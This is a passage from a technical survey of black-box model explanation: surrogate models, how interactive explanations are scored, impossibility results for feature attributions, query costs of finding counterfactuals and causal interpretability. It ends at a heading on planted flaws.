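Most surrogates are finished once they fit well enough. In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) call for a surrogate that is maintained for as long as the model is in use and agrees with every prediction recorded so far. They take this standard from constructive empiricism, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory should fit all observations but need not describe a hidden reality. When a new prediction contradicts the surrogate, a documented procedure must restore agreement.

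The CoBoT algorithm represents the black box as a collection of boxes. Each box covers a range of values for a few inputs and carries one predicted class. For every new case, CoBoT obtains the black box's prediction and uses LIME to select up to three important inputs. If it has no boxes for that selection of inputs, it creates one that holds only the new case. If boxes exist but the case lies outside them all, CoBoT tries to extend one whose class matches the black box's prediction, and makes a new box if it can't. If the case lies inside a box whose class doesn't match, CoBoT dissolves the box and merges its cases again to avoid the contradiction.

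In a simplified example using the hospital's 60% flag, the limit is one input and LIME always chooses age. Flagged patients aged 72, 75 and 82 produce one box, "flagged from 72 to 82". The black box does not flag the next patient, a 78-year-old without condition b, so CoBoT splits the box into flagged boxes at 72 to 75 and at 82, with an unflagged box at 78 between them. If an unflagged 75-year-old comes next, age alone cannot separate that patient from the flagged 75-year-old. CoBoT then raises the limit to two inputs and rebuilds the surrogate from all the stored cases.

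Müller and colleagues tried this on a neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes. After 4,177 cases, the surrogate had only 20 boxes. Only 187 cases (4.5%) had required an update, so most new cases already fit the surrogate. This is encouraging, but the surrogate is guaranteed to agree with the network only on recorded cases.

The number of boxes is also small largely because of LIME. The 20 boxes were spread over 16 different selections of inputs, so at least 12 selections had a single box and therefore a single class. For those, the inputs LIME picked were enough to determine the prediction. But LIME picked the inputs for each case by making 5,000 altered copies of it and having the black box classify them, so a person with only the list of boxes could not predict a new case on paper.

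### Building the surrogate around a question

The person who builds a surrogate usually decides what it will emphasise, so someone who wants to know how a model treats smokers may get rules that never mention smoking. Lakkaraju and Caruana (2017) address this in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* with BETA, which lets users name the inputs they care about. BETA produces two levels of if-then rules. The outer conditions divide cases into groups, and the inner rules give the prediction within each group. If the user names exercise and smoking, BETA builds the outer conditions from those inputs alone. For the risk model, a user who names condition a would get two groups, patients with a and patients without it. In the first group, the hospital flags patients who also have b and are at least 70. In the second, it flags nobody.

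BETA first lists combinations of conditions that occur frequently in the data, then searches for the set of rules with the best total score. The score is higher for rules that agree with the black box, cover many cases, are short, do not overlap, and use different inputs in their outer and inner conditions. Weights set the importance of each goal, and the user limits the number of rules, their length and the number of groups. Finding the best set is computationally intractable in general, so BETA uses a local search that guarantees at least about a fifth of the best possible score. The search uses the black box's labels for existing cases and does not query it about invented ones.

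Lakkaraju and Caruana tested BETA on a neural network that diagnosed depression, using data on about 33,000 people. With five groups, BETA agreed with the network on about 85% of cases. LIME needed about 20 local models to reach the same level. In a study with 33 people, those who had BETA's general rules answered 94.5% of questions about the network correctly and took an average of 160 seconds per question. Another 11 people, who received rules built around the inputs in each question, answered 98.3% correctly and took 78 seconds. Well-targeted explanations therefore helped, but the researchers had chosen the inputs, so the study did not test whether users can find the right ones themselves.

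Even with BETA, every change of target requires a new search. *Prospective Explanations* (Nair and Tommasi, 2022) uses a surrogate that can answer a wide range of questions without refitting. It is a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables with arrows pointing to it. The explainer runs the black box on a set of validation cases and learns the graph and its tables from the inputs and the predicted labels. The user can then click on values for a few inputs of their choice, leave the rest open, and see how likely each prediction is. Exact calculation can be very slow in a large network, so Nair tried taking the graph from experts, limiting the number of arrows into each variable, and leaving out less important inputs. He reports, without giving figures, that these measures did not make the surrogate substantially worse. Numerical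 predictions must be sorted into ranges first, so the user cannot see a change that stays within one range.

Nair and Tommasi demonstrated the system on models that forecast how many people will flee their homes in a crisis. A user can mark a country's human rights situation as "worse" and see the probabilities shift, including those of the other inputs. Nair considers including these indirect effects an advantage, but because the system does not hold the other inputs fixed, it does not answer what-if queries in the sense used so far. In the group of four patients, everyone with b also has a. A network that matched this group would give a 50% chance of a flag for patients with b and no chance for patients without it. It would give the same probabilities for the alternative model g, which ignores b.

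### Fidelity against size

Each of these methods has some way to limit the size of the surrogate, and a tighter limit usually costs fidelity. The four cases of the risk model from age 70 show how much:

| Surrogate | Numbers to remember | R² | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average, −0.875 | 1 | 0 | 1.875 |
| Tree with a split on a | 2 | 0.59 | 1.0 |
| Sum of terms for a and b | 3 | 0.89 | 0.375 |
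| Tree with a split on a, then on b if a is present | 3 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Sum of terms for a, b and ab | 4 | 1.00 | 0 |

Fidelity also depends on the surrogate's form. The tree with two splits needs as many numbers as the additive formula but fits better, because the effect of b is large only when a is present. If the model had no joint term, the additive formula would fit exactly, unlike the tree. Quest therefore tries several forms.

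A surrogate's fidelity also depends on how the explainer measures it. The additive surrogate puts the risk of a patient with both conditions at 65% instead of 73%, and all the others well below 60%, so it flags the same patients as the black box. Craven and Shavlik and BETA's developers measured fidelity as agreement on the predicted class, and by that measure the surrogate would be perfect. Real models can need far more terms than this example, as those in Liu and Yang's audits did.

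### Whether an imperfect copy can explain

Páez argues in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* that a surrogate people can use can still explain the black box, even if it is bound to be inexact. Physicists learn from the ideal gas model, in which molecules are infinitely small and never collide, although no real gas is like that. For Páez, understanding a system means being able to use it and to infer correctly what would happen if something changed. A small surrogate can give people that ability if it approximates the black box reasonably well and user tests show that people can interpret it.

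Páez considers a simpler surrogate more useful than explanations of single predictions, including counterfactual ones. Editing one case after another gives the user isolated facts, whereas a tree shows how they are connected. In one of his examples, Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk. Study participants who used the tree correctly identified high-risk groups more often than those who had a list of rules.

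The weak point is what counts as a "reasonable degree" of approximation. Páez accepts that several surrogates can be equally accurate while using different inputs, and concludes that their value lies in what users can do with them rather than in their resemblance to the black box. But −2 + 3a and −2 + 3b fit the two recorded patients over 70 equally well, yet give opposite answers when b is removed. By Páez's definition of understanding, an explainer should therefore test a surrogate on what-if questions as well as on recorded cases.

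Rudin rejects surrogate explanations for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, so if the black box is still needed, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. If a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and users cannot tell which. When something goes wrong, they have to troubleshoot two models instead of one. Rudin prefers to call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

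This objection is weaker when the user can query the model. The user can then check the surrogate's prediction for a given case with one query, and the effect of a change with a second. A defendant who receives only a printed explanation can't check either. An exact surrogate would make the black box unnecessary only for the model's owner, who could use the surrogate instead.

For owners, Páez's other two examples support Rudin. One is a set of rule lists for predicting strokes, and the other is a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Their developers trained both on data about people, not on a black box's predictions, so they are readable models of the kind Rudin recommends. The checklist used only age and previous failures to appear in court, yet it performed about as well as random forests that used 64 inputs. Rudin reports a similar result for COMPAS, which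 was no more accurate at predicting rearrest than three rules based on age and the number of past crimes.

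## How an interactive explanation is scored

A surrogate can reproduce a model's predictions well and still be wrong about what happens when an input changes. Its score therefore depends on the questions people put to it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a general formula that makes this explicit. The score of an explanation e is its expected error:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D\big(q(f),\, S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

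Here q is a question about the black box f, q(f) is the true answer, and S<sub>e</sub>(q) is the answer that follows from the explanation e. D measures how far apart the two answers are. The query distribution μ weights the questions the explanation has to answer, so L(e) is a weighted average of errors, and lower is better.

Anyone who uses the formula has to choose the questions, the explanations to admit (for example, only formulas with one term per input), and the error measure. The right choices depend on the purpose, and researchers could pick ones that favour their own method. *The Dead Salmons* therefore asks them to state their choices. Once the choices are fixed, the question of which explanation is best has an objective answer.

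The framework also covers feature attributions by treating them as additive surrogates, so researchers can use the same questions to test an attribution and a surrogate built from queries. For example, if D is the absolute difference, using b's Shapley value as the effect of removing b from the 75-year-old gives an error of 0.75.

### The choice of questions

The table gives scores for four surrogates of the risk model for patients aged 70 or over. D is again the absolute difference in log-odds. The three score columns cover the four predictions, the four possible changes to a single condition, and the removal of a or b from a patient who has both.

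| Surrogate | Predictions | Any single change | Removal from a patient with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: −2.375 + 1.75a + 1.25b | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Local: −3.5 + 2.5a + 2.0b | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Tree with a split on a, then on b if a is present | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Wrong constant: −1 + 1.0a + 0.5b + 1.5ab | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The tree gives the most accurate predictions. The last formula gives the least accurate ones but gets every change right, because an error in the constant cancels out when the user compares two predictions.

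The additive surrogate has an R² of 0.89 on the four predictions and misses each by 0.375. It is wrong by 0.75 on every question that flips a or b, while the average true effect of a flip is only 1.5. If the explainer calculated R² for the four effects (1.0, 2.5, 0.5 and 2.0) instead, the result would be 0.10. Someone who cites the 0.89 as evidence that users can rely on the surrogate for what-if questions is using a measure of fit to predictions to support a claim about effects. *The Dead Salmons* lists this kind of mismatch separately from poor fit.

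### Residual risk and non-identifiability

Residual risk is the lowest expected error that any admissible explanation can reach. An additive formula cannot represent the joint effect of 1.5, so its errors on the four predictions add up to at least 1.5, whatever its coefficients. The residual risk for additive formulas is therefore 1.5/4 = 0.375. When residual risk is high, the explainer needs a different form of explanation, because a better fit of the same form cannot lower the error below that level.

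The additive and local formulas both reach this minimum, as do many others. But for a patient with both conditions, the additive formula gives the effect of removing b as 1.25, while the local formula gives 2.0. *The Dead Salmons* calls such a task non-identifiable, because incompatible explanations score equally well. Least squares would favour the additive formula, since squaring penalises one error of 1.5 more than four errors of 0.375, but that doesn't show which answer is right for this patient. If the removal questions from the last column are added to μ, the local formula scores better.

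A preference for simple explanations does not always break a tie either. *The Dead Salmons* gives the example of a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. An explanation that keeps only A and sets B to 0 predicts every output correctly, and so does an equally short one that keeps only B and sets A to 0. But if someone forces A to 1 while the input is 0, the network returns 1, and the explanation with only B wrongly predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the explanation with only A in the same way, which leaves only the explanation that keeps both units.

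More generally, if at least one admissible explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can only reduce the number that do. This is a good argument for letting users choose their own questions, but someone with only query access can change the inputs and not the internal units. In the tiny network, that person could never find out whether the output depends on A, B or both. When explanations remain tied, *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one.

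### Fidelity

The usual fidelity scores, agreement on the predicted class and R², ask only about predictions. The formula for R² is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - s(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - \bar f\big)^2}$$

where f̄ is the black box's average prediction on the chosen cases. R² therefore depends on how much the predictions vary as well as on the errors. Suppose the explainer adds the correct age term to the additive surrogate and includes the four possible patients under 70. R² rises from 0.89 to 0.91, although every error is still 0.375.

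Liu and Yang also report the mean absolute difference in log-odds, which does not have this problem. It is easier to interpret too, since an error of 0.375 shifts a risk of 50% by about 9 percentage points and a risk of 5% by about 2.

### Simulation and editing

Fidelity does not show whether anyone can use the explanation. In simulation tests, a person's answer takes the place of S<sub>e</sub>(q). *The Dead Salmons* excludes studies of this kind from its framework because they measure what people understand, not how well an explanation matches the system. The usual score is a gain over a control condition:

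$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{accuracy without}$$

The control matters because people can often guess what a model will do. One model in Hase and Bansal's experiments predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 and was right about 83% of the time. A participant who knew the true incomes could have scored about 83% without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal therefore showed equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions for each class, so that answering with the true income class would score only 50%. In the counterfactual test, each edited input had a 50% chance of keeping its original prediction, so always answering "no change" would also score about 50%. Participants had to answer every question, because letting them skip some would favour explanations that apply to only a few cases.

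In the forward test, participants first studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated the test. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but seeing the examples a second time might also have helped. A separate group that saw the examples twice without explanations would have distinguished the two effects.

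Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, added an editing task because predicting a model's output may be too hard for people who have seen only a few examples. Their models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Participants guessed the classification, then had three minutes to edit the review to reduce the model's confidence in that classification. They could not change the experience the review described, and the researchers discarded submissions that rewrote or deleted too much. The scores were the average reduction in confidence and the percentage of predictions flipped.

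People can earn credit on these scores with partial knowledge. Someone who knows only that removing a lowers the risk can clear the 75-year-old's flag without knowing about the joint effect or the step at 70. The drawback is that steering a model successfully is weak evidence of understanding it more broadly. The size of a reduction in confidence also depends on the starting point. Lowering the log-odds by 2.0 takes a prediction from 73% to 27%, but takes one at 99% only to 93%.

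### Planted flaws

Auditors usually care more about serious errors than about typical predictions. To test whether an explainer reveals such errors, researchers can plant a known flaw in a model and see whether the explainer reports it. The first score is the share of planted flaws found, which requires a rule for what counts as a match. In Liu and Yang's audits, a report of a planted step had to name the right input and direction and place the step within 10% of the input's range. If ages ran from 40 to 90, for example, a step planted at 70 had to be reported between 65 and 75. For a group of patients whose risk the model underestimated, at least half of the patients in either the reported or the planted group had to be in both. The report also had to put the underestimate at 0.5 or more in log-odds. For an input whose effect had been reversed, naming the input was enough.

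An explainer can raise this score by listing more steps, since one that reported a step at every age would be sure to find the one at 70. The second score is therefore the share of reports that are true. Liu and Yang checked each report on the model itself, without using patient outcomes. A reported step passed if the model's average prediction jumped by at least 0.25 at that point in the stated direction. This share depends heavily on the threshold, and many of the failed reports described real steps smaller than 0.25. Neither score is much use without the other, because an explainer could also get a perfect share by reporting only the most obvious flaw.

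### Length and effort

An explanation may score well on all the measures above and still be too long to use, so Liu and Yang count a surrogate's terms. They also report how many minutes and tool calls each audit took, though one call can contain many queries.

For attributions, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, measure complexity by entropy:

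$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{|\phi_j|}{\sum_k |\phi_k|}$$

H is low when a few inputs receive most of the attribution and high when it is spread evenly. The patient's Shapley values of 1.75, 1.25 and 1.0 give an H of 1.07, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three inputs. Integrated gradients scores 0.68, which counts as simpler, but only because it misses the effect of age. Since an explanation can score better on brevity by omitting real effects, brevity scores are useful mainly for comparing explanations that do equally well on the other measures.

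### When an explanation gives away the answer

Simulation scores are misleading if the explanation contains the output that the participant has to predict. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. In one of their examples, a multiple-choice question asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to. The explanation says that they are likely to be exhausted, and "exhaustion" is one of the options, so a reader can pick the model's answer without learning anything else about the model. Numerical explanations can also leak the output, for instance when a LIME explanation comes with the predicted probability.

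Leakage does not make an explanation bad. Hase and colleagues estimate that explanations written by people leak the answer about 85% of the time in one data set and 97% in another. They therefore adjust the score. An explanation counts as leaking if a simulator can predict the output from it without seeing the input. The adjusted score is the average of the gains in the two groups:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}})$$

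Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 40 percentage points, while the other ten lower it by 10. The ordinary gain is 35 points, but the adjusted score is only 15 because it averages the two groups equally. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) repeats an objection by Pruthi and colleagues that this averaging can fail when leakage is very frequent. With 97% leakage, 3% of the examples would determine half of the score.

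A more direct remedy is to withhold explanations during the test, as Hase and Bansal did in their forward test and Arora and colleagues did throughout their test phase. However, participants then have to remember what they learned, which some participants in Hase and Bansal's study found difficult. Arora and colleagues reduced the problem by giving one test example after every two training examples. Scores from such tests may still understate the value of a surrogate that people would normally keep in front of them. A surrogate fitted in advance doesn't leak the model's answer in the same sense, because it has to predict the test case without access to that answer.

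Even when class names are hidden, an explanation can score well just by revealing them. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models as the users and replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0". An "explanation" that only revealed which class each label stood for outscored every real method. They recommend including such a baseline whenever class names are hidden.

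The simplest way for an interactive explanation to leak the answer is to let participants query the test case itself, which returns the model's exact output. Participants therefore need to commit to a prediction before they can query that case, as they did in Arora and colleagues' study.

### Giving each group the same information

Interactive users also tend to see many more predictions. Arora and colleagues' participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so over 30 reviews they saw the model's predictions for about 225 different texts. Someone who read the same 30 reviews with fixed attributions would have seen 30. If the interactive users did better, the reason might be that they saw more predictions. Arora and colleagues asked whether attributions help people who can already query the model, and they avoided this problem by letting their control group edit reviews too. But the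 study cannot show how much querying helps, because every participant could query the model.

To measure that, researchers have to show each group the same number of predictions. Suppose two people each get six predictions to find the step in the risk model. The first uses the early answers to choose the remaining ages and, as in the earlier example, locates the step exactly. The second is given predictions for ages 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 and 75, and learns only that the step comes after 65 and no later than 70. Any advantage comes from the choice of queries. A third person who only watches the first person's six queries would have the same information, so comparing the first and third would show whether choosing the queries oneself helps beyond the information they return.

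Other quantities may need matching too. Hase and Bansal held the number of examples constant and let participants read at their own pace, but note that one could control time instead. Sun and colleagues compared explanations that highlight single words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases. Because the top-ranked item might contain one word or many, they adjusted the number of items so that each type of explanation revealed the same number of different words.

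Only the predictions the user sees matter for matching, and these may be far fewer than those a program uses to produce the explanation. For example, the three Shapley values for the 75-year-old summarise eight queries. A user who saw the eight raw predictions could work out the effect of removing b, which the three averages do not show.

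## What has been proved about attributions and queries

Reducing eight predictions to three Shapley values loses information. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of models, a user who sees only a SHAP or integrated gradients attribution may do no better than guessing at how the prediction responds to a change in an input.

### One attribution, opposite behaviour

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input receives the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients has both properties for suitably smooth models. So does the version of SHAP that most software computes, which fills in absent inputs with values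 from the baseline data regardless of the inputs present. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but did not prove one.

They treat the user's question as a hypothesis test about one input of one case, within a stated distance of its present value. The null hypothesis might be that raising the input raises the output, and the alternative that it lowers it. The user sees the attributions and applies any rule to choose between the two. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both refer to the model on which the rule does worst. A coin toss scores 0.5 on each, and always rejecting scores 0 and 1, so guessing gives a total of 1. The theorem states that no rule based on the attributions can beat this:

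$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

A model with a single input t is enough to show why. The baseline is t = 0, the case is t = 10, and the user wants to know what the model does between t = 9 and t = 11. Each model in the table is linear between the given values.

| Model | f(0) | f(9) | f(10) | f(11) | Attribution, f(10) − f(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
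| Flat | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Falling | −2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

With one input, completeness fixes the attribution at f(10) − f(0), which is 2 for all three models. Any rule that treats an attribution of 2 as meaning "rising" is right about the first model and wrong about the third. If f(0) in the first row were 2 instead of −2, the attribution would be −2, even though the model would still rise between 9 and 11.

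The general proof works the same way. It starts with any behaviour near the case and any attribution, then changes the model far from the case until its attribution matches the chosen one. Linearity lets the proof handle several inputs one at a time. The proof requires a baseline that gives some weight to values outside the range in question, and a class of models flexible enough to follow the chosen behaviour near the case and straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

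The result applies to two common uses of attributions. In algorithmic recourse, someone wants to know whether to raise or lower an input to get a better decision. In a check for spurious features, an auditor wants to know whether the output responds to something irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The second use can go wrong in the risk model, where the 75-year-old's Shapley value for age is 1.0 although any age from 70 to 80 gives the same prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues also cite an analysis of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and colleagues (2021), who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival result, which does not follow in general.

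The gradient at the case does not depend on what the model does far away. In the table it is 1, 0 and −1 for the three models, so it distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient can detect sensitivity to small enough changes without error, while complete and linear methods may be no better than guessing at the same task. For larger changes, the gradient can be wrong too.

### How far the theorem reaches

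Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated an average over a simple family of models, because a worst-case theorem does not show that misleading models are common. The family is f = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For example, if n = 2, a = 1 and the baseline values have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6, the attribution at x = 1 is −0.6, although the model's slope there is 1. Under their conditions on the baseline, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope for more than a quarter of the models. For n = 2, the sign is wrong at least 28.6% of the time, which is at best slightly better than always answering "falling", which would be wrong 30.9% of the time.

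The theorem doesn't cover linear models, because most attribution methods recover their behaviour correctly. It also doesn't cover inputs with only two or three possible values, such as conditions a and b, or attributions that lack one of the two properties, such as LIME's. It doesn't rule out a new attribution method designed for one particular task, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend research on such methods.

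The theorem also assumes that the user sees only the attributions for one case. Someone who could rerun the method at t = 9 and t = 11 would get 1 and 3 for the rising model, and 3 and 1 for the falling one. By completeness, the totals of two attributions with the same baseline differ by exactly as much as the two predictions, so rerunning an attribution on an edited case is an indirect way to make a what-if query.

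*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once ("complete" here describes the ranking, not a sum). The proof assumes only that there are comparably good models that disagree. For example, the two formulas −2 + 3a and −2 + 3b both fit the recorded patients over 70, but a faithful ranking has to put a first for the former and b first for the latter.

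### Attributions on trained networks

Trained models might behave better than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. They took 20 test cases per data set and made 20 copies of each, with one input moved by up to 10% of its range in either direction. The networks' predictions for these copies gave the true answers to two questions. For recourse, the question was whether raising the input gave a higher average output than lowering it. For spurious features, it was whether the output varied more than in 80% of comparable tests. The researchers then checked how well the attributions predicted these answers, using 40 cut-offs.

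SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME, gradients and SmoothGrad (an average of gradients at nearby points) did much better on some tabular tasks, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. Poor network accuracy cannot explain this, since the networks trained on handwritten digits were 99% accurate. The results are plotted as curves without a summary score, so their closeness to guessing has to be judged by eye.

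The recourse test may have been unfair to methods that use a baseline. It took a high attribution as a sign that raising the input would raise the output, as some published applications do. But for f = 2t with a baseline of 0, a case at t = −1 has an attribution of −2 even though raising t raises f. The tabular data were centred on zero, so many values lay below a baseline of zero. No value can lie below the baseline when the baseline is each input's minimum, and integrated gradients generally did better with that choice. The theorem does not have this weakness, because it allows any rule for interpreting attributions, including one that takes the baseline into account. The test for spurious features does not have it either, because it ignored the sign of the attributions.

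The experiment also shows that direct queries can take little computation. Finding the true answer took 20 predictions per input. Each SHAP explanation of a tabular case combined 100 baseline samples with 500 samples of which inputs to include, which would take about 50,000 predictions if the program ran every pairing.

### The price of a guaranteed answer

Twenty queries can still miss a narrow peak between two of the values tested. To guarantee an answer, the user needs a limit L on how fast the output can change. Suppose the user moves p inputs together, each within a range of width δ, and cares about changes of at least ε. Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying n random points and declaring the model sensitive if any output exceeds the starting value. A model that doesn't respond never triggers this rule, so specificity is 1. They give the sensitivity as

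$$1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^p\right)^n$$

The fraction is the share of each input's range that a peak of height ε must cover, given that the output cannot change faster than L. In the example from Bilodeau and colleagues, L is 1, the range is 0.05 and the change that matters is 0.01, so the fraction is 0.4. For a single input, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. For ten inputs moved together, a random query has about a 1 in 9,500 chance of finding the peak. Bilodeau and colleagues report that over 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 queries, but their formula gives 88% for 20,000 queries and reaches 90% at about 22,000.

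The formula also applies only when the peak lies well inside the range. A peak in a corner can be half as wide in every direction, so with ten inputs it can be about a thousand times harder to hit. An even grid avoids this problem. With these numbers, three values per input are enough to come close to every possible peak, so one input needs three queries, ten need 59,049 and twenty need about 3.5 billion. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no query method can avoid this kind of exponential growth in the worst case. Testing ten inputs separately takes only 30 queries but misses any effect that appears only when several inputs change together.

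### The cost of finding the nearest counterfactual

The number of queries needed to search for the smallest change that reverses a decision grows similarly. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, measure the size of a change by the number of inputs it alters. The obvious method tries changing each input alone, then every pair, and so on. If there are 100 yes-or-no inputs and the smallest change that reverses the decision alters three of them, this method can take 166,750 queries.

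Their algorithm is much faster when the model is monotone, meaning that raising an input can only ever push the decision in one direction. The hospital's 60% flag is monotone, because having a condition or being older can never remove it. A model in which very low and very high blood pressure both lead to a flag is not. For a monotone model with d inputs and a nearest counterfactual Δ changes away, the number of queries is at most

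$$S^{O(\Delta)} \cdot \log d$$

Here S is the largest number of inputs that can each reverse the decision on their own in any single case, and O(Δ) means at most a constant multiple of Δ. For the flag, S is 3, because removing a, removing b or lowering the age would each reverse the decision for the 75-year-old. Adding a thousand inputs that the model does not use would leave S at 3.

The logarithm comes from changing many inputs at once. Suppose one of 1,000 conditions decides the flag and the patient has none of them. Trying them one at a time can take almost 1,000 queries. Switching on 500 together shows which half contains the deciding condition, and repeated halving finds it in about ten queries. Blanc and colleagues proved that any search that changes one input at a time needs a number of queries proportional to d, even for a model this simple.

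For counterfactuals that need several changes, the algorithm uses a decision tree exactly equivalent to the model, but builds only the branches it needs. If changing one input reverses the decision, the tree must test that input on the path the case follows, because changing any other input leads to the same leaf. If two changes are necessary, the tree must test one input on the original path and the other on the path the case follows after the first change. The number of candidates therefore depends on the depth of the tree, which S limits, not on the total number of inputs. The algorithm returns every smallest set of inputs to change.

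Monotonicity reduces the number of queries needed to explore the tree. To check whether all cases on a branch get the same decision, the algorithm queries two cases, one with every open input at its lowest value and one with every open input at its highest. If both get the same decision, so does every case in between. This check would fail for a model that flagged patients with exactly one of two conditions, because the model would flag neither a patient with both conditions nor a patient with none. Monotonicity also means that for an input with many values, such as age, the algorithm needs to try only the most extreme one.

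The algorithm chooses which inputs the tree tests by looking for a certificate, a small set of inputs whose values determine the decision. In a monotone model, a certificate never needs more than S inputs. *Certification with an NP Oracle* (2022) cites Leslie Valiant's observation that finding certificates is probably intractable for models in general, since even checking one is.

The guarantee matters mainly for models with very many inputs. The best upper bound in *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022), an earlier paper by the same researchers, grows with the eighth power of the certificate size. For a size of 3, this factor alone is 6,561, more than the 1,003 queries needed to try changing each input of the enlarged risk model on its own. Monotone models can also be hard to search. Suppose a model flags everyone with at least four of 25 conditions, and also patients with one secret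 combination of three. For a patient with none of the conditions, a counterfactual with four changes is easy to find. To find the nearest one, the explainer has to search 2,300 combinations of three, and it needs over 1,100 queries for an even chance of success. Blanc and colleagues used models of this kind to prove that no algorithm can do substantially better than theirs in the worst case.

### Questions about a changed world

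With enough queries, a user can answer any question about a model with finitely many possible inputs, but queries may never be enough to determine what the model would have predicted had the world been different. *From Black-box to Causal-box* (Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim, 2025) studies this problem for image models. In its main example, a model rates the attractiveness of a face, and the user asks what it would have predicted if the person had smiled. A smile also raises the cheekbones and changes many pixels, so the user cannot just edit one input. Hwang and colleagues call a class of models causally interpretable for a question if all models in the class that match the same observed data give the same answer.

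Models that predict directly from pixels never meet this definition, whichever features the question changes. In one example, one model responds to the smile itself and a second responds to another trace in the image that always accompanies a smile. Their predictions agree on all observed images. If a smiling person had not smiled, only the first model's prediction would have changed, because the other trace would have remained.

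Concept-based models, which predict from labelled features such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones", avoid hidden traces but can fail for a different reason. Suppose a model rates a face as attractive if the person is smiling or has high cheekbones, and that 60% of smiling people and 30% of others have high cheekbones. The probability that a smiling person with high cheekbones would still be rated attractive without the smile is 30% if a person's cheekbones with and without a smile are independent. It is 50% if everyone who has high cheekbones without a smile also has them with one. Both assumptions fit the data, and no number of queries to the model can decide between them, because its formula is the same in both cases and the missing information is about faces.

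Hwang and colleagues proved exactly when the problem disappears. Let T be the features the model uses and W the features the question changes. The model is causally interpretable for the question if and only if

$$T \subseteq W \cup ND(W)$$

where ND(W) is the set of features that are not downstream effects of anything in W. The model can therefore use a downstream effect only if the question also sets its value. Checking this requires knowing what the changed features affect, but not the whole causal graph. When the condition holds, the answer comes from an ordinary what-if query. The explainer extracts the features from the image, overwrites the ones in question, keeps the rest and reads off the new prediction.

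In the risk model, suppose condition a can cause b, but b also has other causes. If the 75-year-old had never had a, the log-odds would be −1.5 with b still present and −2.0 without it, and it may be impossible to tell from the data which is more likely. The formula meets the criterion for a question about b, or about a and b together, but not for one about a alone. A model without b would meet the criterion for a alone, but could not use b to help predict a patient's risk.

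Hwang and colleagues proved that this trade-off is general. Adding features to a model can only reduce the set of questions it can answer, and requiring answers to more questions can only reduce the set of features it may use. For any list of questions there is exactly one largest permitted set of features, so a developer knows which features to remove.

Hwang and colleagues tested this on artificial images of coloured digits, where the digit influences whether a bar appears at the top. The most accurate model used the digit, the colour and the bar, but its estimated answers to what-if questions about a different digit had large errors. A model that did not use the bar was less accurate, but its answers to these questions were correct. All the models' answers were correct for questions about a different colour, which has no downstream effects. Hwang and colleagues also built a model of attractiveness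 for real photographs that used only smiling and gender. It predicted higher attractiveness if a person had smiled, which agrees with common sense but can't be checked, because nobody can observe the same moment with and without the smile.

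## Tests on models with planted flaws

Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a model trained on real data, so it is hard to check whether an explainer's findings are correct. Researchers therefore plant flaws themselves. They can corrupt the training data, for example by giving every photograph of a bird the same kind of background. The flaw then arises through training, as a natural one would, but the researchers have to confirm that the model learned it. They can also train a normal model and add a function to its output, which lets them set the flaw's exact size and location.

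### Attributions and planted bugs

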